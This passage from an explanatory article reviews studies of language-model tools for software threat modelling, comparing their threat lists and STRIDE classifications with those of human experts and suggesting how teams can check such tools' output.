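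Eight outside raters largely agreed with the team on how serious the threats were. They scored a sample of 25 threats with an early version of AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the team's. A measure that allows for different patterns of chance agreement gave 0.80 out of 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters received each threat with its deployment already chosen, so the test did not measure whether they would have found the threats themselves.

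### How do the tools compare with people?

The results in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) were much less favourable to language models than Adamov and colleagues' 92.9%, which might suggest that the models are close to replacing experts. The study collected 56 threat models from six tools that use language models, for two systems involving biometric authentication, and compared them with four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but their relative performance was low, especially on the threats that represented expert work.

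The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Practice applications contain mostly well-known kinds of flaw, which probably appear many times in a language model's training data. An expert may add threats that depend on how one system works. The benchmark scores may also be too low, since software matched the threats by similarity of meaning and could miss a correct threat described in unusual words. A valid threat that no person had listed would earn no credit.

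*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats that were missing from the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

Mollaeefar and colleagues also found that how a tool prompts its model affected the results about as much as the model's reasoning ability did. A better model may therefore not be enough to fix a tool with poor prompts.

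Small models are bad at sorting threats, which is a narrower task than finding them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could sort six threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. It scored 52 configurations, multiplying each F1 score by the share of answers that were usable.

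The best configuration scored 68.75%, but only eight of the 52 configurations beat the 56% that a program would score by ticking all six categories for every threat. Some outputs contained made-up categories or explanations that contradicted the answers, and none expressed uncertainty. Extra training on security or telecoms text didn't reliably help.

Six threats are too few for precise conclusions, and the results don't apply to the strongest models. In an earlier test by Carleton University, larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached at most 72% accuracy on a similar task, but those models are also old now.

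### Can a team leave the job to a tool?

The studies support using a language model to widen a team's list of threats, but not to replace the person who checks it. ThreMoLIA covered many more known flaws than a fixed library did, including the AI flaws that the library missed entirely, which helps a small company with no security specialist. But the tools did poorly when compared with expert work, and their output changed with the prompt and the documents. The tests of ThreMoLIA and STRIDE-GPT also did not measure how many of their threats were false alarms.

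A plausible but poor list is also risky because a team may stop looking once it has one. On the Shostack + Friends blog, Adam Shostack criticised a published example from GPT-5.4 as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". One of his complaints, that the example starts with assets and attackers instead of his four questions, is partly a matter of taste, since several respectable methods start from assets. His broader warning is consistent with the 2024 pilot, in which inexperienced people accepted the first advice they received.

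It therefore makes sense for a team to write its own list before it looks at the tool's. It can then run the tool several times, merge the results and have someone who knows the system examine every new entry. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a set of slides by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, suggests that a good entry describes the particular system, explains why the threat matters, identifies the design flaw and proposes a fix. An entry such as "Prompt injection may affect the model" does none of these, though it would earn credit in most coverage tests.

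### What nobody has measured

None of the five main studies measures whether systems with a threat model suffer fewer incidents than similar systems without one. This would be hard to measure because serious incidents are rare, victims may not notice them, and companies that make threat models probably take other precautions too. Intermediate results would be easier to measure, such as how many listed threats led to a design change and whether a later attack test found fewer weaknesses, but none of the five studies measures these either.

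The studies also don't test how well a team describes its own system, which is perhaps the step where it is most likely to go wrong. Each method or model started from a diagram, a description of the system or a ready-made threat. A real team has to draw its own diagram, and may forget that its browser loads images or that its assistant keeps notes. A tool that scores 93% on a complete diagram could do much worse on one that leaves out the boundary an attacker will use.

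A team can run a small test by listing the weaknesses that attack tests, bug reports and incidents have revealed in its system over the past year. Someone who hasn't seen the list then makes a threat model from the old design documents, and the team counts how many of the listed weaknesses the threat model includes. For each one missing, the team can check whether the diagram left out a component, the catalogue lacked the attack, or the analyst saw the threat and dismissed it.
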